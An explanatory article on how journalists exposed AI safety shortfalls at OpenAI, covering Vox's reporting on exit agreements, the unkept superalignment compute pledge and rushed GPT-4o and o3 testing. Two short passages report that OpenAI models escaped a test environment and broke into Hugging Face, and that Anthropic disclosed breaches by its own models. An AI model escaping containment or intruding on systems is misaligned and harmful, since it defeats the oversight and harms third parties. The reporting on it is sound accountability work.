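# Investigative journalism and the exposure of AI safety shortfalls

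## Why would the public need a reporter to learn of an AI safety shortfall?

Investigative journalism on AI safety compares what AI developers promise about safety with what they do. These developers are mostly a handful of companies, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and Meta. They train large general-purpose models that they acknowledge could do serious harm, for instance by helping people build weapons. Since 2023 these companies have published pledges on how they will test their models and when they will hold one back. Reporters have checked some of these pledges against leaked documents and the accounts of employees, many of them anonymous.

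The public needs reporters because an AI company makes its safety promises publicly but controls access to the test logs, staffing plans, launch deadlines and internal rules that show whether it kept them. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained of this in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about the limits of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, and that the companies had only weak duties to share some of it with governments and no duty to share any with civil society. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

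A safety shortfall is a gap between what a developer promised or implied about safety and what it did, whether or not it broke a rule. The clearest case is a broken explicit promise. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported for Fortune that OpenAI had publicly pledged a fifth of its computing power to work on the most dangerous kind of AI and, according to his sources, never delivered it. The public could not check this because only insiders could see how the company divided its computing power.

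A developer can also keep a promise in form but not in substance. OpenAI had told the White House that it would test new models rigorously, and it did test GPT-4o before launching it in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that July that testers had compressed the evaluations into a single week to meet the launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. Whether this was a shortfall depends on how much testing one thinks "rigorous" implies, but without the story outsiders would not have known how short the testing was.

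Some practices are not covered by any promise. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement clause, which forbids them to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's signatories, refused, putting nearly $2 million of his equity at risk, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. OpenAI's safety pledges to the White House did not mention exit contracts, so a critic has to argue from what the company implied, such as the duty to "earn the people's trust" in the preamble to those pledges. This makes the case for a shortfall easier to dispute.

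### The promises and their limits

A voluntary commitment is a developer's public safety pledge that no law enforces. The best-known set dates from July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) commits the signatories to red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find out what harm it can do) with outside experts. They also agreed to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to publish a report on every significant new release, including its safety tests.

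The pledges have important limits. The reporting duty covers only public releases, so it does not reach an unreleased model, even if the company uses it internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a recent unreleased model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as held back until it could meet the company's safety standards. For dangerous capabilities, the signatories promised to publish test results only to the extent that publication is "responsible", and each company judges that for itself. The pledges were to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force. On the day of the announcement, an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), pointed out that the pledges did not settle who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

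Two years later Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments. They looked for evidence in each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on the security of model weights, but a zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public documentation. The company may have done the work without publishing it. The researchers also deliberately excluded leaks and press reports, so the 2024 stories about OpenAI's computing pledge and its one-week tests did not affect its score. The study is a good measure of disclosure, but no study that relies on company publications can measure conduct.

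Developers make more detailed promises in their safety frameworks, which are written policies on which risks they test for and what they will do at set danger levels. The idea came from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, and the first company policy appeared in September 2023. Twenty companies have since promised to publish one, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve that had. The public can tell without a reporter whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to see from outside whether the company follows it.

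Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), everyone who applies the safety rules answers to the company, and only they see the full results. The framework sets two danger levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. An internal group of OpenAI leaders advises on safeguards, management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

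This became a practical question in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already passed its own red lines*, Nolan (2026) quoted several specialists who thought the models had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. One of them, the founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, conceded that the phrase about severity levels left room for doubt. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about the threshold.

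Companies also change their safety promises, so anyone who alleges a breach must first establish which version applied at the time. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since 2023, and after the break-in OpenAI committed to revising its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can or will do something dangerous, and it may be run before or after release. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic tested how much the model helped novices with biological tasks and how well it could automate work on acquiring pathogens. Developers report such results in a system card, a document published with the model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. These cards can contain unwelcome news. In the card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, OpenAI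 acknowledged that the model without its safeguards was close to giving novices real help with known biological threats. But the developer writes the card, and a reader cannot tell from it alone how long the tests took or which results the developer left out.

Some of this is no longer voluntary. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and European Union law now imposes related duties. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices match both. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office. But the legislature exempted those reports from California's public records law, according to the bill digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), so the public may not learn of the incidents.

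### Routes to the public

The developer may disclose a shortfall itself, as Anthropic did on 30 July 2026 when it reported breaches by its own models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Anthropic had stopped testing its technology on cybersecurity problems. An affected third party may also speak first. Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had compromised its systems before OpenAI traced the agent to its own models. Outside evaluators such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, can publish what they find, though they usually depend on the developer for access.

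Governments can collect reports and call witnesses. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the US Senate in September 2024 that he had resigned because he no longer trusted the company to make responsible decisions by itself. He asked for an independent oversight body and mandatory transparency (Saunders, 2024). Lawsuits can bring internal messages and sworn testimony into the court record.

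Watchdog groups mostly compare published documents with one another. In February 2026, the Midas Project warned that OpenAI might have released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without protections that OpenAI's framework required for internal use. OpenAI replied that the protections applied only where high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it said the model had not demonstrated. The quoted words appear in the framework's description of the risk, but not in its list of required safeguards. A careful outsider can find this discrepancy by reading the framework, but would need OpenAI's tests to judge how autonomous the model was.

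The press is the remaining route, and it overlaps with the others. For example, Fortune covered the Midas Project's complaint. The first disclosure is the earliest public account of a shortfall, and it helps to identify its source separately for each fact. In the July 2026 case, Hugging Face was first to disclose the intrusion, and OpenAI was first to say whose models were responsible.

### How an investigative story is made

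Such a story usually starts with a tip. Nolan ends her article with her address on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, so that readers can contact her securely. The reporter and source then agree on terms. RTDNA's *Using Confidential Sources*, guidance from an American association of broadcast journalists, advises both sides to agree on what "on background" and "off the record" mean. It also suggests that newsrooms require reporters to tell a manager who the source is before the story airs. The reporter therefore knows who an anonymous source is, and the editor often does too, but the name is kept from readers and the company.

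A reporter may freely use information given on the record and name the speaker. Under the Associated Press definition, repeated in News Literacy Matters' *What is the purpose of ‘background’ or ‘deep background’ quotes?* (2023), information given on background may be published "only under conditions negotiated with the source". Typically the source withholds their name but agrees to a description of their job. The reporter may not publish information given off the record. The Associated Press prefers named sources. Under Washington Post guidance on the Accountable Journalism site, reporters who can't name a source should avoid bare phrases like "informed sources" and describe the person as closely as they can.

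Next, the reporter looks for corroboration from other people who saw the same events or from documents that record them. For its story on GPT-4o, the Post had three people familiar with the matter, who feared retaliation. Three colleagues may share one impression, so a document or an admission is stronger evidence.

The reporter then asks the company to comment on the findings. Its response can confirm some facts even as it disputes others. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Post, on the record, that the company "didn't cut corners". But a member of the team responsible for the tests, speaking anonymously on the company's side, confirmed that they had taken a single week and admitted that the timing had been "squeezed", while maintaining that a week was enough. By publication, the two sides agreed on how long the tests took but not on whether that was adequate. Fortune learned less when it asked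 about the Critical threshold in 2026, because OpenAI sent a general statement about its review of the incident that neither confirmed nor denied the allegation.

The people who supply these stories often leak, passing confidential information to an outsider without the company's permission. Whistleblowing is the reporting of suspected wrongdoing, and the law protects it only for certain subjects and recipients. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that, under the statute, an employee who works on serious safety risks may take a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. The list does not include newspapers, so if an employee gave the same memo to the attorney general and to a reporter, SB 53 would protect only the disclosure to the attorney general.

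If the proof of a safety shortfall is inside the company, and the people who can supply it want to stay unnamed, one would expect reporters to disclose it first more often than anyone else. This reasoning supports the claim that the press is the main channel through which the public learns of AI safety shortfalls. The claim is true only if reporters have made more of the first disclosures than developers, evaluators, governments, courts, watchdog groups or injured parties. The disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 count against it. No tally can include the shortfalls that nobody has disclosed.

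## How did Vox expose OpenAI's exit agreements?

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements with departing employees. The reporter, Kelsey Piper, relied mainly on the company's own contracts, letters and emails. OpenAI conceded within a day that the central term existed, so the argument that followed was mostly about what its executives had known.

Vox's story grew out of the resignations of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, within days of the company's launch of GPT-4o on 13 May. The two had led OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever wrote warmly about the company's future, while Leike at first wrote only "I resigned." Outsiders wondered whether OpenAI had forced them out or was hiding a dangerous project, and hardly any former employees would talk.

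In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published on 17 May, Piper (2024) attributed former employees' silence to an exit agreement she had seen. It forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose all their vested equity. Piper also cited Kokotajlo's public account of what he had given up by refusing to sign.

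The ban on acknowledging the agreement made the story hard to confirm by asking former employees, since anyone who had signed would break the terms by answering. With a copy of the contract, Piper could describe the terms without asking any signatory to vouch for them by name.

### What a departing employee had to sign

The agreement had force because of how OpenAI pays its staff. Employees often receive most of their expected compensation as equity, a stake in the company that OpenAI calls "Units" in its documents. The equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, on a schedule in the employment contract. In a second Vox story, on 22 May, Piper explained that staff tend to think of vested equity as they do salary already in the bank.

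To keep their vested equity, departing employees had to sign a general release. Ordinarily, an employee who signs one gives up the right to sue the employer over past events. OpenAI's version also contained a non-disparagement clause and required the employee to keep the agreement secret. Employees who had read only that they would have to sign a "general release" would have had little reason to expect a lifelong ban on criticism.

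Each side in a contract normally gives the other something, which lawyers call consideration, but OpenAI offered only to let employees keep equity that had already vested. Although non-disclosure agreements are common in Silicon Valley, companies there rarely threaten vested equity. Piper consulted four specialists in employment and labour law. One of them, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called the threat "egregious and unusual".

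It was uncertain how much of this a court would have enforced, and an employee would have had to risk their equity to find out. IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he’s embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024) noted that the limits of non-disparagement clauses are often unclear, and that the National Labor Relations Board, a US labour regulator, had severely restricted their use.

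Suppose a safety researcher leaves OpenAI on 1 March with vested units worth $2 million on paper. She receives the exit documents that day, and they expire after seven days, as they did in two cases that Vox reviewed. She has until 8 March to find a lawyer and decide, so she asks for another week. In one of the real cases, a company representative answered such a request by repeating the seven-day limit. Another employee, who had asked for two more weeks, received a warning that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity".

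She also faces a longer deadline. Under the separation letter that Vox published, an employee had to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units. If the period runs from her departure, it ends on 30 April. Even if she thinks there is only a one in ten chance that OpenAI would cancel her units, her expected loss from refusing is a tenth of $2 million, or $200,000. She gains only the freedom to criticise her former employer, which pays nothing. If she signs, she could still lose the equity over a critical remark years later.

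Vox reported that most of the former employees gave in. One man who did not sign and took legal advice then received different papers from OpenAI. In these, the company dropped its threat to cancel his units and warned that he would be excluded from future "tender events". OpenAI is a private company, so its staff cannot sell their equity on a stock exchange. They have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets them sell to approved buyers. Someone excluded from every tender offer might own $2 million of equity and never be able to sell it.

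### Altman's reply

OpenAI did not answer Piper's questions in time for the first version of her story. A spokesperson then said in a statement that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company told Piper they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

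Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on social media on 18 May. He repeated that the company had never clawed back vested equity, adding that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". But he acknowledged that earlier exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling it, which he said should never have been there. He wrote that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

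Altman conceded the most damaging part of Piper's report, that OpenAI's exit papers had put earned equity at risk. His claims that the company had never carried out the threat and that he had not known about it still needed checking.

### The signatures

Former employees and other sources had given Vox hundreds of pages of documents before the 22 May story. When the man who had refused to sign challenged OpenAI's right to take his equity, the company cited the incorporation documents of the holding company that handles employees' stakes. Piper read those documents, found that they appeared to give OpenAI that right, and then turned to the signature page. Vox published the key papers with the article so readers could compare her account with the originals.

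Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, a vice president who had recently left, had signed the separation letter with the 60-day deadline. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the restrictive agreement, and Altman had signed the incorporation documents on 10 April 2023. Under those documents, a former employee who did not sign a general release within 60 days would lose vested equity. OpenAI could also reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, and could decide who took part in tender offers.

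Altman's signature proves that, thirteen months before his apology, he formally approved papers that let OpenAI cancel vested equity. "Full stop" was therefore a poor description of the rules he had signed. The signature does not prove that he knew what OpenAI's staff were telling people who resigned, or that he had read the clauses, since chief executives routinely sign long documents that lawyers have drafted.

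Altman's post was about a provision in the "exit docs", but he had signed the incorporation documents. As Vox described it, the clause in those documents required a general release, and someone could read it without learning that the release would ban criticism. But they would have learned that departing employees could lose vested equity, which was what had embarrassed Altman. The documents are consistent with either carelessness or dishonesty. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got there without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologized for the distress caused but did not answer directly.

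The evidence on Kwon is harder to explain away. In a message to staff that also leaked to Vox, he said that the provision dated from 2019, that "the team did catch this ~month ago", and that he was to blame for its going unnoticed so long. Yet the letter with his signature contained the threat in one plain sentence, addressed to the people it threatened. A company can reproduce an executive's signature on a standard letter, however, so the letter does not show that he was aware of the sentence.

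If Kwon's dates are right, people inside OpenAI noticed the problem around April 2024, but the public did not learn of it until Piper's story. OpenAI may have intended to correct the exit papers quietly. Vox quotes an email from that spring holding a departing employee to the seven-day limit, but does not establish whether the company sent it before or after noticing the problem.

Altman also claimed that OpenAI had never clawed anything back, and Vox produced no document recording a cancellation. Kokotajlo had believed that he was giving up his equity, which is evidence that OpenAI made the threat but not that it carried it out. Even if Altman's claim was true, the documents about tender offers show that OpenAI could have made a person's units impossible to sell without cancelling them. Asked about this tactic, a spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been eligible to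 sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", but did not address people who had refused to sign.

Other outlets drew different conclusions from the same signatures. Business Insider wrote that the new story raised questions about Altman's claim of ignorance. Gizmodo went further and wrote that the documents "suggest Altman did know", though a signature alone cannot establish that he knew.

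The strongest accusation came from Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, who said in a sworn declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the agreements (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). Markov had since joined Anthropic, a competitor, but he also told Goldman that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegation. As The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* summarised it, Markov's reasoning was based on Altman's denial and the documents with Altman's signature, which was much the same evidence that Vox had already published.

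The judge refused to accept the former employees' brief because its factual assertions did not help her with the legal questions then before her, according to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The court never weighed those assertions, and the ruling left open whether Altman had lied.

### The reversal

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported that Altman and other executives took questions about the contract at a staff meeting on the day of the second Vox story. That evening, OpenAI told Vox that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and release former employees from the ones they had signed. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now," the company said in its statement.

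The company wrote to former employees on 23 May, six days after Piper's first story. CNBC saw the memo and published parts of it. OpenAI told each recipient that they might have been informed that they had to sign "a general release agreement that included a non-disparagement provision" to keep their vested units. This was confirmation, in the company's own words, of the mechanism that Vox had described. The memo went on to promise that OpenAI had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed. It would also not enforce non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms in other contracts. (A non-solicitation term typically stops a former employee from recruiting old colleagues.)

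In its public statement, OpenAI released former employees "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage them. Mutual clauses are usually negotiated, and the other party may want to keep them. But they still restrain criticism, and OpenAI did not publish how many people had one. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the first report of the release, said it covered "a majority of past employees".

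Some readers doubted that even this many had heard from the company. *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that nobody had confirmed that every former employee received the message, and that anyone still under the contract could not complain about being left out. The writer suspected that OpenAI might have skipped some prominent safety researchers, but gave no example.

Another post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, approached the same problem through the "warrant canary", a statement on a company's website that it has never received a secret order to hand over client data. If such an order arrives, the company deletes the statement, and users can infer what happened without the company breaking its duty of secrecy. Similarly, former OpenAI staff who are free to criticise the company can say so, and the silence of the others becomes a weak sign that they are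 not free to, since people may also stay silent out of indifference or to remain on good terms with a former employer. The post noted how few people had publicly confirmed their release.

In her second Vox story, Piper pointed out that OpenAI had promised not to cancel anyone's units but had not promised to let everyone sell them. Former employees told her that the incorporation documents gave the company so many ways to retaliate that giving up one of them offered limited comfort.

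### Why the terms mattered for safety reporting

Piper had no explicit safety pledge to cite, so she argued from what OpenAI had implied. Its leaders had long said that they wanted outside oversight of a technology they considered risky, and co-founder Greg Brockman had told her in 2019 that getting "broad input" was an important focus. In her view, binding the people who knew OpenAI's work best to permanent silence contradicted the leaders' stated wish for outside oversight.

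The non-disparagement clause went further than an ordinary duty of confidentiality, which protects secrets such as the design of a model or the results of unpublished tests. It forbade even criticism based entirely on public facts. Under OpenAI's terms, a former safety tester could have put her equity at risk by saying that a published safety report seemed thin to her, and she could not have told a journalist why she was declining to comment.

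The exit agreement also made it harder to interpret what former employees did say. When some praised the company and others left without comment, outsiders could not tell whether they were content or constrained by the agreement. Because the agreement was secret, most readers had no reason to discount the praise until Piper's report.

Not all former employees stayed silent. On the day of Vox's first story, before OpenAI had released anyone from the agreements, Leike wrote publicly that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo had kept his freedom to speak by refusing to sign. People also passed the contract itself to a reporter despite the clause, although the sum at stake presumably deterred others.

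As CNBC described it, the memo announcing the reversal dealt with criticism and recruitment, and did not free anyone to hand over confidential material. When current and former employees complained in public that June, they mostly made the kind of statements the memo allowed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quoted Kokotajlo's charge, first printed in the New York Times, that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do anything a person can. This insider's judgment is useful, but an outsider would need internal records to test it.

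The brief in the Musk case is better evidence of a change. Twelve former employees signed it under their own names in April 2025, accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission. Most of them had held posts in safety and alignment research or policy, according to Goldman. Kokotajlo, one of the twelve, had never given up his right to speak, but any of the others who had signed the old agreement could have lost their equity for making the same accusation a year earlier.

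## What did reporters find about rushed safety tests and unkept resource pledges?

Vox had OpenAI contracts it could print, but the reporters at Fortune, the Washington Post and the Financial Times who investigated the company's safety work over the following year relied mostly on employees and testers, nearly all of them anonymous. They asked how much computing power OpenAI gave its safety researchers and how much time it gave its safety testers. Outsiders can't see either, and OpenAI's promises about both were vague enough that people could dispute whether it had broken them.

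### A fifth of the computing power

AI companies train and run their models on large numbers of specialised chips called graphics processing units, or GPUs. The industry calls this computing power "compute", and a research team's share of it limits which experiments it can run. OpenAI announced Sutskever and Leike's superalignment team on 5 July 2023 and gave it four years to reach its goal. OpenAI wrote in the opening lines of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort".

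This was a large amount for a research team with no product to sell. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). He later told the New Yorker that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool", so the promise mattered to OpenAI's staff as well as the public.

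Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team, and on 21 May 2024 Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received the promised compute. About half a dozen sources who knew how the team worked told him that OpenAI reviewed each team's compute budget every quarter and that superalignment's came nowhere near 20%. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra GPUs for new projects, known as "flex" compute. According to the sources, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

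These details make the story more credible than a general complaint about priorities would be. Budgets and refused requests normally leave records, and Kahn named two executives who could have contradicted him. Neither the executives nor the company replied to Fortune.

The sources had reasons to be bitter, since OpenAI had just broken up the team and they had lost a dispute over its budget. They asked Kahn for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity, which the exit agreements put at risk at the time. But Leike had already written under his own name that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", which supports the claim of a shortage. He did not mention the 20%, so his post doesn't show how large the shortage was.

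Kahn's sources also disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence as Altman returned. One source objected that the team had been short of compute from the beginning. A power struggle may have caused much of the shortage if the five were right, while the other account would mean that OpenAI had hardly begun to keep its promise before the struggle broke out. The disagreement makes it slightly less likely that the sources coordinated their stories, since they would probably have agreed on this part too.

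The team did publish some research, including a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. One source told Kahn that the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that four people who had worked on the team or closely with it estimated its actual share of the company's compute at between 1% and 2%. The newsletter writer thezvi quoted the passage at length in *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team said that most of this compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". According to the New Yorker, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

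The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputed. Farrow and Marantz had hundreds of pages of internal documents for their wider investigation of Altman, as Tech Brew noted, but they attributed the estimate of 1% to 2% to the four people. Some of the four may also have been among Kahn's half a dozen sources, so the two reports can't be counted as ten independent sources.

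### What was the 20% a share of?

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or even 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

OpenAI's announcement promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years". A reader could easily take this to mean a fifth of all the compute the company would own as it grew. The difference was large because OpenAI was buying chips quickly.

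To illustrate the scale with invented numbers, suppose OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023 and its total doubled every year, reaching 20,000 in the second year, 40,000 in the third and 80,000 in the fourth. A chip-year is one chip running for one year.

| Meaning of the pledge | Chips in year 1 | Chips in year 4 | Chip-years in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all the chips OpenAI has each year | 2,000 | 16,000 | 30,000 |
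| 20% of the July 2023 chips, every year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 5% of the July 2023 chips, every year | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 1% of the July 2023 chips for three years, then 17% | 100 | 1,700 | 2,000 |

The most generous interpretation of the pledge gives safety researchers fifteen times as much compute as the least generous. The words "to date" rule out the most generous interpretation, because they base the pledge on the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The remaining interpretations give the team between 100 and 2,000 chips in its first year, the only year it existed.

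All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never had anything close to 20% of the July 2023 compute. In the example, that means it had far fewer than 2,000 chips but could still have had 500, so a company that had planned on 5% a year could claim to be on schedule. The New Yorker's estimate of one or two per cent makes that defence much harder, because it amounts to only 100 to 200 of the original 10,000 chips. Even if OpenAI had doubled its stock by the time it disbanded the team, the team would have had only 200 to 400. For 2% to equal 500 chips, OpenAI's stock would have needed to grow to two and a half times its original size in ten months.

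Only the schedule that leaves most of the compute to the final year fits an estimate that low. OpenAI disbanded the team in the first year, so the team could never have received that compute. In principle, the company could still spend it on the same problem elsewhere before the four years end in July 2027. But if OpenAI's leaders had such a schedule in mind, Murati would naturally have told Leike that his compute was coming later. If she instead told him that the commitment had never been realistic, they probably had no schedule.

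OpenAI's defence concerned which work counted towards its 20% pledge. Five US senators (2024) wrote to Altman on 22 July, citing the Fortune story among others, to ask whether the company planned to honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage it was devoting to safety. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) paraphrased OpenAI's 31 July reply as saying that it would continue to uphold its promise to give 20% of its computing resources to "safety-related research over multiple years". NDTV quoted Altman as writing the next day that the company had committed the previous July to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company".

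Altman had a point about the team. In 2023 OpenAI called superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but also wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute". Kahn described the pledge more narrowly than the full text did, as a promise to give the team itself 20% of OpenAI's computing power.

His account of what work the compute was for had less support. OpenAI had promised the compute for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and it expected the other teams to contribute to that. The same announcement described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on misuse, disinformation and bias. If the 20% covers all "safety efforts", the pledge is far easier to keep than the published one, because OpenAI can count the compute it spends on stopping ChatGPT from giving harmful advice, which it would need to spend anyway to sell the product.

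After the resignations, OpenAI said it had moved the superalignment researchers into its broader research organisation. Holmes wrote an article in The Information titled *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but conceded that critics had good reason to be sceptical. The move made the compute pledge harder to check, because instead of looking at one team's budget, somebody would have to decide project by project how much of a large research division's work counts as superintelligence alignment.

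There is strong evidence that OpenAI gave the team far less compute than its members and most readers of the pledge expected. It is less certain that the company broke the pledge's literal terms, which allow compute used by other teams to count and allow compute to be provided late. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing how much of the compute it had secured by July 2023 has since gone to superintelligence alignment.

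### A week to test GPT-4o

The Washington Post investigated how much time OpenAI had allowed for safety testing, in an article published on 12 July 2024 and reprinted in the Sun Journal. OpenAI had pledged to the White House that it would test rigorously, and it had set up a preparedness team to look for catastrophic risks. Altman had said that the company aimed to set "a new high-water mark for quantitative, evidence-based work". GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply the team's new testing framework.

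Three people familiar with the tests told the Post that staff felt pressure to rush them to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

The party does not prove that OpenAI assumed the newest version of GPT-4o would pass its safety tests. A representative of the preparedness team told the Post that he had spoken to Murati and other leaders in April because he could see that time would be short. They agreed that if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The company could therefore reasonably expect to launch something in May and book a party for it. But the fallback plan also shows how firmly OpenAI was holding to the date, since it apparently intended to launch one version or the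 other whatever the tests found.

The representative said the team held "dry runs" in the weeks before the launch so that it could start testing as soon as it had the model. The representative said it also arranged for human evaluators in different cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's internal advisers on safeguards, that they would have limited time to analyse the results. Much of this supports the company's claim to have taken the tests seriously. The warning is more worrying, because it means that the schedule left the people interpreting the results short of time, as well as those running the tests.

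In October, Fortune (2024) reported from its own sources that staff had been given nine days for the tests. The Post had reported one week, a small enough difference that the two outlets may have been counting from different starting points.

The White House commitments required testing inside the company and by outside experts, but set no minimum time for it. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, told the Post that the company had "conducted extensive internal and external" tests to comply with the commitments and had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The Post did not report that OpenAI had skipped the outside tests or launched the model before it had any results, either of which would have been a much clearer breach of its pledge.

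A pledge without a time limit can still imply one. When a contract sets no deadline, courts commonly infer a reasonable time from its purpose. For safety tests, that would be long enough to find the dangers the tests are meant to find and to act on the results. By this standard, the case against OpenAI is incomplete. The preparedness representative said a week was enough, many employees had expected the model to pass, and none of the Post's sources claimed that the tests had missed a dangerous capability.

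But people at the company did not defend the process as a model for the future. The representative said that they were "rethinking our whole way of doing it" and that afterwards the team had told itself, "Let's not do it again." Some of this may have been about exhausted staff, since Held acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. But Held also told the Post that OpenAI had committed to giving the process more time in future. The GPT-4o tests are best seen as falling short of what "rigorous" would suggest to an ordinary reader, not as breaching any term that OpenAI had signed.

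### Days where GPT-4 had months

Although OpenAI had committed to allow more time for testing, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had been giving testers just days to evaluate its newest models. The story had eight sources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) describes them as a mixture of OpenAI staff and outside testers. That is a broader base than the Post had. Outside testers do not depend on OpenAI for salary or equity, though they may depend on it for access.

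Reporters mainly compared o3, OpenAI's newest model, which was then about to be released, with GPT-4, which the company released in March 2023 after six months of testing. One source recalled that there had been "more thorough safety testing" when the technology was less important, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. Sources blamed the rush on competition with companies such as Meta, Google and xAI.

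The Financial Times also made two claims about the content of the tests, which The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported along with OpenAI's responses.

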